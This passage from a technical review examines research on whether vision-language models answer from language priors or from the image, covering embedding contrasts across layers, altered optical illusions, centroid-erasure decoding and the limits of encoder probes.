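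In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared the last token's vector at each layer with and without the image in ten models. They divided the questions by whether removing the image changed the answer. From a certain layer onwards, the vectors differed much more for questions whose answer changed. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, this began between layers 18 and 20, slightly later than where Zhou and colleagues found a strong relationship with the output.

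The two groups have to differ by the last layer, because the researchers defined them by the model's answers. Where the change occurs is more interesting, and it fits with the other evidence that visual information affects the answer mainly in the second half of the language model. On VLind-Bench, which tests visual reasoning against common expectations, the size of the difference after this layer also correlated with correct answers (0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 0.15 before it).

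### Altered illusions

Classic optical illusions can test whether a model answers from memory or from the image, because many models have learned the correct answers. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles seem to differ in size because one has large circles around it and the other has small ones. A model that recognises the illusion can answer that they are equal without comparing them. If someone makes the two central circles clearly unequal, the remembered answer is wrong.

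Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this with 27 illusions at several strengths. They also made control images without the parts that cause the illusion, such as the surrounding circles. Each image came with two opposite questions, for example whether the circles were the same and whether they were different, and a model had to answer both correctly.

GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. It gave the memorised answer nearly every time, although its average of about 48% resembles guessing. On the control images, which had no familiar illusion, its accuracy fell from 96.6% to 52.2%, so it missed about half of the differences, some of which may have been small. The illusion accounts for the further fall from 52.2% to 4.5%.

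Sun and colleagues summarise this by dividing the drop on illusions by the drop on controls:

$$R=\frac{91.7-4.5}{96.6-52.2}\approx 1.97.$$

They take a value well above 1 as a sign that memory overrides vision. The Qwen models all scored below 1, which they attribute to weak visual processing, and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to combine the two influences. If this is right, the same wrong answer has different causes in different models, and results from Qwen2.5-VL-3B may not explain GPT-5's errors.

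However, a low $R$ can have causes other than weak vision. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose $R$ was 0.13, gave the same answer to both questions in an opposite pair 47% of the time. Those pairs earn no credit whatever the image shows, so the model's accuracy has less room to fall. Misunderstanding the questions could therefore produce a low $R$ even if the encoder represented the circles well.

### Changing the text without changing the encoder

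If the prior hides visual evidence, weakening the prior should improve accuracy with the encoder left as it is. Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, tried a method of this kind called centroid erasure. They grouped a model's internal vectors for text into 256 clusters and computed the average of each cluster, its centroid. They then moved the vector $x$ of every text token after the image towards the nearest centroid $\mu$:

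$$x'=\mu+\alpha\,(x-\mu).$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ leaves a token unchanged, and setting $\alpha=0$ replaces it with its centroid. On six tasks from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, fully replacing the text tokens lowered the average accuracy of seven models by 25.9 points. Doing the same to the image tokens, at a later layer, lowered it by 6.5 points. Paruchuri and colleagues caution that this isn't evidence of a harmful prior, because the degraded text includes the question and the answer options.

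To improve accuracy, they ran the model twice, once normally and once with $\alpha=0.4$, and combined the scores for each answer:

$$\text{score}=\text{normal}+(\text{normal}-\text{degraded}).$$

Suppose option A scores 2.0 normally and 2.5 with degraded text, while B scores 1.8 and 1.5. The combined scores are 1.5 for A and 2.1 for B, so the answer changes from A to B. The method penalises answers that the model favours when the text is degraded. It weakens a language prior if that prior remains when the text is degraded. But the formula also amplifies the effect of the question's exact wording, which could improve an answer for reasons unrelated to the prior.

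On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, average accuracy over the six tasks rose by 3.3 points from 69.0%. The method corrected 75 wrong answers and made 50 correct ones wrong. The largest gain on any task was 16.9 points, but only when the researchers chose the best $\alpha$ for that task after seeing the results. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.4, four of the seven models improved and three got worse, one by 6.8 points, so the average change was almost zero. Moving the vectors the same distance in random directions gained only 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which suggests the centroids matter for this model, though the researchers tried only one set of random directions.

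A comparison with blank images does not settle why centroid erasure helps. An older method, language-contrastive decoding, targets the language prior more directly than centroid erasure by subtracting the scores a model gives when it has no useful image. A version that used blank images correctly answered 37 questions that centroid erasure got wrong, but missed 36 that centroid erasure got right. If both methods removed the same prior, they should mostly have corrected the same questions. A more direct check would be to apply centroid erasure to blank images, because any gain that remained could not come from better use of vision.

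### Failures without readable evidence

The figures from Zhou and colleagues also show that these results do not rule out encoder failure in every case. In 50.2% of the cases where the 3B model gave the familiar count, and 37.5% of those where the 7B model did, the true count did not meet their criterion at any intermediate layer. The encoder may have failed to represent the extra leg or stripe in these cases.

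The model may also have represented the count in a way the probes could not detect. They read only the last token's vector, so they would miss a count that was recoverable from the image tokens but absent from that vector. A probe trained on photographs of separate objects may also fail on the legs of one animal or the rows of a board. These percentages are therefore not estimates of how often the encoder is at fault.

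Some VLMBias results show signs of purely visual difficulty. The five models scored 17.6% on altered shoe logos but 0.4% on altered car logos, which are usually much smaller in the picture. Vo and colleagues suggest that size is the reason, although enlarging the whole image had little effect on accuracy. Their encoder probe's 95.3% accuracy can't settle the matter because the probe was tested on animal legs, not logos.

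All these experiments used clear images. Blur or fog could remove the extra leg from the features, and the model would still answer "two", but for a different reason. To separate the two causes under a distribution shift, researchers would have to probe the encoder on the shifted images, for the questions that the model gets wrong.
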